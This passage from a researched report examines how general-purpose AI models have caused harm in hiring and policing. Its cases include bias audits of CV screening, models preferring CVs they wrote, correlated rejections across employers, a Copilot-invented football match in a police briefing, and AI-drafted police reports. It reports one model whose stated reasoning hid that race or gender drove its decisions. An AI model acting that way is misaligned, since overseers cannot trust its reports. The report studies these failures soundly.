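GPT-3.5-turbo was the only 2023 model tested and the only one to favour white or male candidates. Every later model either favoured Black and female candidates or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they train models after pre-training. This explanation fits the results, but Gao and colleagues did not test it. They also cannot show that other models from 2023 favoured the same groups as GPT-3.5-turbo.

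The average gap understates how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest race gap, at 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. These figures imply that the candidate with the Black name won about 2,180 of those pairs and the candidate with the white name about 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average.

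Other audits have had mixed results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) lists studies in which GPT models ranked CVs differently by race and gender, and a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names. In research on India, one study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

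The studies disagree partly because they test models of different ages, but more because they word the task differently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit set in Japan, notes that most recent studies find models favouring women, but describes one in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine slant of advertisements for jobs in male-dominated fields. Comparing candidates side by side can also give a different result from scoring them separately, as the dialect studies found.

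Some of the reported bias may be noise. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit in which tied scores and a preference for whichever candidate came first or last mattered about as much as race or gender. If researchers always put the man's CV first, they could mistake a preference for the first CV for a preference for men. They can prevent this by running every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of runs.

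### Adding the name of a company

Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Marks, who works at Anthropic, found another reason audits disagree. Earlier studies had reported that telling models not to discriminate removed nearly all measurable bias. Karvonen and Marks repeated two of the earlier tests, one with short invented scenarios and one with real CVs from IT workers, and included one of four anti-discrimination instructions in every prompt. As before, the models showed almost no bias.

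They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt and the same instructions against bias, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates. The gap for Mistral Small, a model with public weights, rose from 2 points to 11. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found in most of the newer models.

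The details combined in ways that were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was causing the bias, but when they deleted it, the bias stayed about the same size.

Removing names from CVs would not reliably prevent bias. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous CVs, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning on those CVs never mentioned race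 or gender.

These tests were still simpler than real hiring, since most prompts had no detailed job description. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to be highly selective, so the researchers used an older Claude model for that part. An audit can also miss a bias when a model rejects almost everyone, because the gap between groups cannot then be large.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by editing the activations of four models with public weights. They ran each model on texts that differed by race and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, u, along which the activations varied with race. As the model read a CV, they changed each activation v:

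v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people averaged 1 on this scale and texts about Black people averaged 3, the edit would put every candidate at 2. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked on the CVs that hinted at race through a university, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Three of the models lost about one point or less on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and the fourth lost 3.7 points.

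This is the best evidence from employment that insight into a model's workings could prevent harm. The insight is limited, because the edit works without explaining why a company's name brings out the bias. The researchers also had to know which trait to look for, so the method could not have protected the payroll clerk unless someone had already suspected a penalty for carers.

Limited access is another obstacle, because a vendor that uses a model through a developer's online interface cannot edit the model's activations, although the developer could. The vendor can still use its customers' real prompts to run the test that exposed the bias, and can repeat the test whenever a prompt changes. The bias can therefore be detected here, but finding it takes much more work because the model is opaque.

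### CVs that models wrote

Applicants use language models too, which creates a bias unrelated to race or gender. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common and had seven models produce their own versions. They then asked models to choose between versions. After allowing for differences in quality, most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, GPT-4o most of all. The results were less consistent when models compared their own CVs with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no steady pattern.

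Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. For example, if people who wrote their own CVs had a 20% chance of being shortlisted, applicants who used the employer's model would have a chance of about 25% to 32%. Accounting had one of the largest gaps.

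Telling the model to ignore where a CV came from, or combining its votes with those of smaller models, cut its preference for CVs it had written over human ones by 17% to 63%. A vendor could try either of these simple remedies without access to the model's internals, but only if it knew about the problem. Developers and vendors had reason to look for it, because computer scientists had already found that models favour their own text in other tasks.

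Privacy International found something similar in commercial products. In January and February 2026 it tested the platforms Talenteria and Manatal by creating ten identical job listings and ten candidates with identical CVs. Both platforms gave the same CV different scores, and on Talenteria the difference could determine whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Both also gave higher scores to CVs produced by ChatGPT, even though they left out the names of employers and universities.

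That result is weaker evidence of self-preference than it looks. ChatGPT had used the language of the job description in its CVs, so the platforms may have rewarded matching words. It is also unclear how much of Talenteria's scoring comes from ChatGPT. The inconsistent scores are a clearer fault, which any customer could have found by submitting the same CV twice.

### Interviews by an AI voice agent

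Audits of CV scoring show whether a model treats similar people alike, but not whether it helps an employer hire people who do the job well. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a large field experiment, comes closer to answering the second question. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

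The main comparison covered 53,660 applicants, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans, and the number who started work and stayed at least a month rose by 18%. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Jabarian and Henkel also report, in the 2026 version of their paper, that the people hired were no less productive. Transcripts showed that the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to hiring.

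According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Applicants found the AI agent less natural than a human interviewer, but nearly four in five of those given a choice picked it. The experiment covered only one recruitment provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

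A second set of experiments, *Better Together* (2025), gave some recruiters an AI-written report on each candidate's interview with an AI. The report gives recruiters more information, and completing the interview may also show that a candidate wants the job more. But only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes, completed it. An employer that made the interview compulsory would lose the other three-quarters, including any good candidates who lacked the time or disliked the idea of being interviewed by an AI.

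In both studies the AI collected information and people made the decisions, so neither is evidence that a model should score or reject applicants by itself. The voice-agent experiment still provides the kind of evidence that doctors get from randomised trials, which the garden-centre chain lacks.

### Recruits on the wrong training course

In autumn 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was trying to hire 10,000 people by the end of the year and used an AI tool to sort their CVs. Recruits who were already law enforcement officers could take four weeks of online training. Everyone else was supposed to spend eight weeks at a training centre in Georgia, learning immigration law and how to handle firearms. The tool put many people with no police experience in the four-week group, and ICE sent them to field offices without the proper training, according to The Independent's *AI error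 pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, which relays a January 2026 NBC News report.

The story rests on two unnamed officials. According to The Daily Beast, they said the tool had classified most new applicants as law enforcement officers. They also said that field offices give further instruction, which the people affected had probably received. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* reports that the number of recruits involved is unknown.

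Neither the tool's developer nor the kind of model it used is public, so the case is limited evidence about general-purpose models, and the tool may not have used one. A simple keyword filter searching for "officer" could make the same mistake, for instance by counting a compliance officer as police.

If ICE's tool for classifying applicants did run on a general-purpose model, the model's developer could easily have foreseen this use, since developers' policies cover hiring. The developer might have seen CVs and classifications passing through its interface, but not that a classification decided how much firearms training a recruit got. ICE could see that, and could also see that the tool had labelled most applicants as experienced officers, which ought to have looked odd in a recruitment drive open to people without police experience.

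Catching the error did not require understanding how the model worked. If one in five of the people labelled as officers had no police experience, a clerk who read 20 of their CVs at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one mislabelled person. Haste and the lack of a check explain this case better than the model's opacity does.

### Choosing which contracts to cancel

Officials in the second Trump administration also turned to language models when cutting the federal government. In February 2025 NBC News reported a plan to have a language model assess employees' emails about their week's work to help judge whether their jobs were necessary. Much more is known about the use of language models on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former members of the armed forces.

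President Trump had ordered a review of all the department's contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used language models to read the contracts. He instructed the models to mark as "munchable" anything that did not directly support patient care. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and prompts, and concluded that neither Lavingia nor the models had the knowledge to make that judgement.

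The program marked more than 2,000 contracts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Some had direct links to patient care, and the program greatly overstated the value of some contracts. The department cancelled about 600 contracts, including ones for gene-sequencing devices used in cancer research and for tools to improve nursing care. ProPublica reports that many staff could not see who had made the final decisions, so it is hard to establish how many of the cancellations resulted from the program. Lavingia said that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it.

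The models were general-purpose and followed written instructions. ProPublica describes the models as outdated and the instructions as conflicting. The developer could have expected a government to use them to read contracts, which is ordinary office work, but would have found it harder to foresee that someone with no experience of health care or procurement would use them to pick contracts for cancellation in a month. Usage policies might not have covered this use, since their strictest rules concern decisions about individuals, and the parties to a contract are organisations. If the program ran through an online interface, the developer could have seen the prompts but not what officials did with the answers.

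A perfect explanation of the models would have shown that they applied a vague instruction to documents that did not contain the answer. Anyone who knew the hospitals could have pointed this out after reading the prompt. Comparing a sample of the results with the contracts would have exposed the invented values. The opacity that mattered most to the department's staff was that they could not find out which people had decided what.

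### Ten rejections from one model

One employer's mistake costs an applicant one job, but many employers may now make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose a capable payroll clerk applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of capable applicants. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. If all ten rely on identical scores with the same cut-off, the chance is 30%.

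Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. On one public set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. An employer that avoids its competitors' supplier may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

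Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models' differences from the researchers' ratings had an average correlation between models of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because if the researchers were too harsh on a CV, every model that rated it fairly would seem to make the same error.

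In a simulation with these ratings, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same ranking. Some of the excluded applicants were surely unsuitable, so the 20% figure does not measure wrongful exclusion.

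Two papers from 2026 report strong agreement on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events that either happened or did not. But two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have a correlation of 1 on this measure, because the outcome sets the error for both. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studied copies of the same model. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

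N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten copies and the measured correlation of 0.68, that comes to 1.4. Ten employers using copies of one model might likewise give an applicant little more than one real chance, although judging a CV is a different task from forecasting.

Bommasani and colleagues have the best data from real hiring, though not on general-purpose models. They studied pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on short online games, using task-specific systems trained on data from people already doing the job. Their records cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The systems gave negative recommendations on 42% of applications on average, so if every decision had been independent at that rate, only about 0.016% of these people would have got ten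 negative recommendations.

Part of that difference must come from differences between the applicants, because someone who does badly at the games for one employer may be a weak candidate for others too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections in the experiment with 83,000 applications were close to independent. But the economists who ran it designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for all the employers to reject. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the 4% came from sharing a vendor.

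The pymetrics data also show how an average can hide a group's disadvantage. Across all positions, the systems recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which is above the 0.8 below which American regulators become concerned. In 10.6% of individual positions, however, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 by more than chance would explain. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a public employment service in which overall parity similarly hid differences by age and salary.

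Employers who use the same general-purpose model may still reach different decisions, because they write different prompts and set different cut-offs. The inconsistency that Privacy International found would also help prevent identical decisions, since the same CV might score badly one day and well the next.

### Whether uniform rejection is a wrong in itself

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a single arbitrary rejection usually does not wrong anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to have employers pursue their own interests sensibly. When one system applies the same arbitrary rule across much of an industry, however, it shuts the same people out of a large share of the available jobs. Creel and Hellman argued that a harm that size needs a justification,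 and an arbitrary rule has none. This exclusion could happen even if the system passed every test for racial or gender bias. They proposed making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that uniform scoring doesn't leave more people without work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without one whether the employers share one ranking or use 90 different ones. A rejection by one employer also doesn't guarantee rejection by the next, because the first employer's favourite is no longer available and the runner-up moves to the top. The calculation with ten employers assumes that each will hire anyone above a fixed score, so that fewer rejections mean more jobs.

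Kim and colleagues found some support for this reply when they simulated a market in which each employer could hire one person. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the employers used the same model, since the top candidates received several offers and could choose. People who sent many applications also had less of an advantage. But the employers did worse, because a shared model's mistakes went uncorrected. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point as the stronger objection to uniform scoring, which is that different rankings pool more information about candidates and give unusual candidates a better chance of being tried.

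Their reply is effective against the claim that shared models create unemployment, but less so against Creel and Hellman's objection that the same people lose every time. One person out of work for ten months is worse off than ten people each out of work for one month, because long unemployment drains savings and harms health. If a shared model marks down carers for no good reason, counting the unemployed on a given day will not show who they are or how long they have been looking for work.

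Uniform rejection is also hard for most of the people involved to detect. Each employer knows only its own decision, and an applicant rejected by ten employers gets ten emails that do not mention a model. A vendor they share may hold all ten scores. Many employers rely on the same few vendors. HireVue's algorithms screened applicants for more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies in 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Nearly all of the largest 500 use software from Workday, which is defending a class action over alleged discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues could measure repeated rejection at pymetrics because the company gave them its records and had no veto over their findings. A vendor that uses a general-purpose model could count repeated rejections in its own database without knowing why the model gave anyone a low score.

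## Policing: reports, intelligence and calls for service

The best-documented police cases involve AI-generated text that officers passed on to someone else, such as a briefing for a city's safety panel or a report for a prosecutor, whereas hiring decisions often rest on a score or a yes-or-no output.

### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no Maccabi fans in the ground. Three weeks earlier the city's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the council on such events, had decided they should not attend. The panel relied mainly on West Midlands Police, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs. The force had at first planned for away fans to come, but it shifted towards a ban because of its view of the disorder in Amsterdam a year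 earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax.

The force made its fullest case in a written report for the panel's meeting on 24 October. According to that report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, looked into the affair for the Home Secretary. One interviewee told him that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

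Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs on 1 December 2025 that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to say that Copilot had produced it, and apologised. The committee concluded that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him that Copilot was used. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs, who had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

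The match was one of eight inaccuracies in the force's report that *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed for the Home Secretary. Most of the others concerned Amsterdam, and they generally made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous than the evidence suggested.

| West Midlands Police's report | Dutch police and official Dutch reports |
|---|---|
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
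| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| The disorder injured several police officers | One officer suffered hearing loss |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | 1,200 officers |

### What Copilot contributed

MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, though it is unclear which ones. The figure of 5,000 officers looks like a human mistake, since Dutch commanders told Cooke they had mentioned that number to the force in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption".

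The false match cannot have caused the original ban, because the panel made that decision on 16 October, eight days before the match first appeared in the report. It could have helped to keep the ban in place, since the panel's chair had promised to treat the report as a fresh look at the question. The claims about Amsterdam may have mattered more. Some of them were in a letter that a senior officer sent the chair on 10 October, and the committee understood that an AI search had supplied part of that letter. The officers who briefed the panel on 16 October did not repeat the false claims, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

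Even so, the force was already leaning towards a ban. The chair had written on 9 October to ask for a clearer reason for its preference, and the letter of 10 October was the reply. Cooke found that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessments. He also found that some material in the 24 October report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. An officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police. The force had not asked police in other countries about Maccabi's more recent matches, and it consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban.

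The risk of disorder was real, and some of it came from Birmingham. The force had reliable intelligence that people there were calling on one another to "arm themselves" before the match. MPs and Cooke both thought the force had put too much weight on the visiting fans when it explained its decision.

Copilot supplied a football match that never took place and some false or exaggerated claims, in a form that officers could paste into a document. These reached the panel because of poor checking. The force had itself assessed the official Dutch reports, which contradicted its story about the river. The ban would probably have gone ahead without Copilot, though the written case for it would have been weaker.

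Guildford retired in January 2026. The JC reports that Scott Green, the acting chief constable, suspended Copilot across the force "until further notice" and said the force would use AI again once it had guidelines. On 26 August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It sees signs of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

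Microsoft could easily have foreseen that office workers would ask Copilot for facts and put the answers in a report, since such assistants are largely meant for this kind of work. It had no particular reason to expect this briefing. The use was also hard to detect. The force had not authorised it, and the chief constable still did not know about it ten weeks after the report went to the panel. Microsoft may have had a record of the query, but not of where the answer went.

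Understanding how the model works would have helped little here, because checking a list of Maccabi's past matches would have exposed the false one within minutes. Interpretability might one day let a developer warn users that a model is guessing. A careful researcher would act on that warning, but a force that had overlooked the Dutch reports in its own files might not have.

### From body-camera audio to a police report

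Police also use general-purpose models for the more routine job of writing incident reports. In April 2024, Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, launched Draft One, which writes the first draft of an officer's report. Hundreds of American departments now use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). In Warren, Michigan, officers who tried it wrote as little as 10% of the text themselves. These reports guide charges and plea negotiations, and because nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas, a report may be the main account of events that anyone in the case reads.

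*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how officers use Axon's program to write reports from camera audio. Software turns the audio into a transcript, and the officer enters a few facts, such as the type of crime, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest. Axon's program sends all this to a model from OpenAI (GPT-4 at the time) with Axon's instructions to write a police report. The model returns a draft with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the draft, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's records.

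Background audio can introduce errors into AI-drafted police reports. In Heber City, Utah, Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television during a police call, and the resulting report said the officer had turned into a frog. The department had been trying two AI report-writing tools, Draft One and Code Four, since December 2025. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) attributes the error to Draft One and cites Sergeant Rick Keel as saying that the episode taught the department the importance of correcting the drafts. The department continued the trial with more review.

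Transcription adds more errors. If software transcribes a 2,500-word call with 98% accuracy, the transcript still has 50 wrong words, and the language model has no recording to check them against. A white paper by the ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, cites studies finding that speech recognition does much worse with African American English. A department could therefore get less reliable reports about Black residents even if the model that writes them has no racial bias.

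The model then has to turn fragments of conversation into a narrative. In October 2026, Australia's ABC News described a test of Draft One on an old case involving a hidden firearm. As Fradella and White recount it, the draft stated that the person with the gun had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who reviewed it caught the mistake, reporting that the woman had said on the recording that there were "no threats or anything like that". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raises the subtler case of a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening, which the draft presents as agreement or even a confession.

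The frog error was harmless because nobody could believe it. SmarterArticles gives the example of a draft that says a man reached *into* his waistband when he had reached *toward* it. A tired officer could easily miss that error, and the draft's wording might be used to justify a shooting.

Draft One also works only from what people say, not from the video, so its draft omits a raised fist or a smell of petrol unless someone mentions it. In the department that Adams and colleagues studied, training taught officers to say aloud what they were seeing and doing. This gives the model more information, but an officer's running commentary can then become the main evidence for the officer's own report.

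### Whether the drafts save time

Axon's best-known figure, an 82% cut in report-writing time, comes from a testimonial by the police in Fort Collins, Colorado. In October 2026 the company was still claiming to halve the time, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026).

Adams and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter is a lieutenant. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. For each of 755 reports, they measured the minutes between opening the form and submitting it. The last column of the table gives 95% ranges calculated from their published estimates.

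| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated change with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

The first row is almost useless, because some reports stayed open for so long that they swamp the rest. The other rows leave those reports out, which could mislead if Draft One affected which reports ran long. Adams and colleagues also analysed all 755 on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of the longest. They estimated a change of −0.023 with a standard error of 0.104. The time with Draft One, divided by the time without it, is then likely to lie in this range:

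e^(−0.023 ± 1.96 × 0.104) ≈ 0.80 to 1.20

The officers with Draft One could have been anywhere from 20% faster to 20% slower. This rules out Axon's claims for Manchester, but not a saving of 5% or 10%. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the trial, went further in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), saying that the tool "didn't save any time".

One likely reason is that, besides writing the narrative, officers have to enter every witness, suspect and piece of property into a database, which Draft One does not do. Many officers already used templates for common incidents. Barter thinks checking and correcting the drafts also took time.

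Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to EFF, their deputy chief said they had hoped for significant savings but did not find them, partly because officers had to spend time reviewing the drafts. A study of a different AI tool found that it added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to the ACLU.

Axon replies that its figures reflect the experience of many agencies. A spokesperson told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*) that Draft One saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes a report, or about 40% of the 55 minutes a report had usually taken in Manchester. Other departments may gain more than Manchester did, but with no comparison group, there is no way to know how long those 100,000 reports would have taken without Draft One.

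Officers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much time the tools save. About half of those who used Draft One in the Manchester trial believed that it had saved them time. In Heber City, Keel put his own saving at six to eight hours a week, according to Particle.news' *Utah Police Press On With AI Report Trials*. Barter's explanation is that officers think less when they use the tool, so the work feels quicker. That may help a tired officer at the end of a shift, but departments are paying for the tool to save time.

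### Whether the drafts are any good

Axon also promises better reports. Its own study found that Draft One improved terminology and coherence and kept reports about as complete and neutral as before. In a later experiment, Adams et al. gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of almost 22 years. Twenty of the reports came from Draft One, but the supervisors did not know which.

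The raters did no better than chance at guessing which reports were AI-assisted. They gave both kinds of report about the same overall rating and approved about 22% of each, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. Adams estimates the accuracy difference as roughly a fall from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its p-value is 0.038, so if the two kinds of report were equally good, a difference this large would turn up by chance about once in 26 tries. The supervisors rated six qualities, so one such result would not be very surprising. All six ratings favoured the officers' own reports, but the same people gave all of them, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many mistakes it contained when checked against the recording.

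The supervisors in the experiment rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect of a tool that cannot use the video, but approved them as often as the others. Those approval rates are hard to reconcile with the ACLU's reassuring reading of the experiment, which is that polished AI prose does not fool experienced police managers.

### The draft that disappears

Counting mistakes would be easy if departments kept the drafts. In 2025 EFF examined police records and Axon's manuals and found that Draft One did not keep a draft after the officer had copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the drafts to the versions an officer goes through in a word processor.

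The comparison with a word processor is weak because the AI model writes the first draft. If the final report contains a false statement, nobody can tell whether the model or the officer introduced it. This could let an officer who lied blame the software, and leave an honest officer unable to prove that the software was at fault. A department also cannot find out how much its officers change the drafts before signing them.

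Some departments could not identify which reports officers had written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the end of each one, so it could search for the product's name, and it found more than 3,000 from about four months. Axon was tracking the use of Draft One internally, and when a Colorado department struggled to find the AI-assisted reports a journalist had requested, the company exported the list for it.

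This opacity comes from Axon's choice not to keep the drafts, not from the billions of weights in OpenAI's model. The missing drafts matter because testing, the usual answer to a model that nobody can explain, can't show whether officers corrected the errors in actual reports. A department could take 300 recordings from closed cases, have the tool draft a report from each, and compare the drafts with the recordings. If 1% of the drafts reversed something important, as in the Australian test, the department would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At that rate, about 30 of Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports would have started from such drafts. Officers may have corrected them all, but without the drafts no one can check.

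### Objections from prosecutors and the ACLU

The case for Draft One is partly that many American police departments are short of officers. Axon says officers can spend up to 15 hours a week on what is essentially data entry, according to Police Magazine. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that no Axon product had received a more positive reaction. Departments stress that the officer remains responsible. A spokesperson for the police in Boulder, Colorado, told Westword that every report is still "100 percent the responsibility" of its author.

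Smith acknowledged that prosecutors never want an officer to testify that the AI wrote a report. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any narrative written with the help of AI, though it said that it did not fear advances in technology and hoped such reports would become reliable. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI report-writing tools, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

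Memory is a harder problem because better software would not solve it. A trial may come a year or more after the incident. Adams, a former police officer, argues that writing is a way of thinking, and that people remember a report they wrote better than one they only read. The ACLU considers the effect on memory impossible to fix, even in theory. Adams does not think departments will give up these tools, so he suggests that officers start with their own notes or a spoken account, let the model tidy it, and then edit every sentence. This might reduce the effect on memory, but it would also take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

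Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, also objects that a company selling both police equipment and report-writing software has an interest in how reports describe its equipment. Axon, for example, makes Tasers and could in principle instruct the model to play down their use. Stanley raises this as a concern and does not claim that any company has done it. Vendors treat their instructions as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot rule this out by reading them, but they could test for it by giving the software transcripts that differ only in the brand of the weapon.

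On 2 December 2026, The Independent called AI police reports a growing concern as more departments use them, according to *AI Police Reports Are a Growing Concern*, a post on the website Drudge Retort.

### Laws on AI-drafted reports

Until October 2025, Utah was the only state that required police to disclose when AI had helped write a report, according to Kiowa County Press. California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October. The law requires a disclosure on every page, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The department must also name the program, have the officer sign the report, and keep an audit trail.

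California requires police departments to keep the first draft of a report for as long as they keep the final one, and to identify the footage behind it, according to the California Senate. This is the state's most important rule on these reports. The law defines a first draft as one that AI alone produced, so comparing it with the signed version shows what the officer changed. EFF pointed out while the bill was pending that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply. Lawmakers also added a clause stating that a draft is not the officer's official statement, according to the California Legislature. This presumably protects officers from having to answer for mistakes they corrected.

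Other states have taken different approaches. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026) compares four states that were early to regulate police use of AI. It describes California's approach as aimed specifically at report-writing, and Texas's as focused more on transparency and due process.

None of these rules requires anyone to explain the model. But under California's rule, a defence lawyer who obtained the draft and the footage would have most of what they need to show that a sentence is false and where it came from.

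Axon built Draft One to draft police reports, and OpenAI's current policy requires the company's approval for police work, so the use itself was foreseen. Axon could see which reports used its product, but some of its customers could not, and a defendant in a state without a disclosure rule may never find out. Insight into the model might help explain why it turned "no threats" into threats, and a developer could perhaps use that to make such reversals rarer. But the officer in Australia found the error by comparing the draft with the recording, and the error about the frog could be caught just by reading the report.

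### Videos from the front door

Police also respond to calls from the public, and a model could advise people on whether to call. In 2024 Jain, Calacci and Wilson gave versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude real videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras and asked whether a crime was happening in each video and whether to call the police.

The models almost always answered that there was no crime or that they could not tell, although 39% of the videos showed one. They still recommended calling the police for about 20% to 45% of the videos, depending on the model. Some models were less likely to recommend it in mostly white neighbourhoods, even after the researchers controlled for other differences between the videos. The models had not been given the cameras' locations. The skin tone of the people in the videos made no significant difference, so a test of skin tone alone would have missed the neighbourhood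 pattern.

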